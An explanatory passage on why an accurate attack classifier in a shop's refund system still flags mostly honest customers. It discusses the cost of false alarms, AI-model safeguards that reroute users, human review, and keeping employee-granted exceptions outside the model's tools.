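When attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly honest customers. Suppose 20 of a shop's 20,000 refund requests in a year are attacks, and a classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It flags 18 attacks and about 200 honest requests, so more than nine in ten flagged requests are honest. Raising the threshold for flagging spares some honest customers but lets more attacks through.

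Anthropic accepted some false alarms when it released a powerful model in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the model's safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Rerouted users got an answer from the older model instead of a refusal. The shop can do something similar by sending flagged requests to an employee. At five minutes each, the 200 honest requests flagged each year would take about 17 hours.

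Server-side checks also refuse some legitimate requests. If a customer misses the 30-day refund deadline because they spent five weeks in the hospital, the server refuses the refund regardless of the reason. These refusals are at least easy to predict from last year's refunds. Employees who used to grant exceptions in these cases need a way to keep granting them, under their own login and outside the model's tools.
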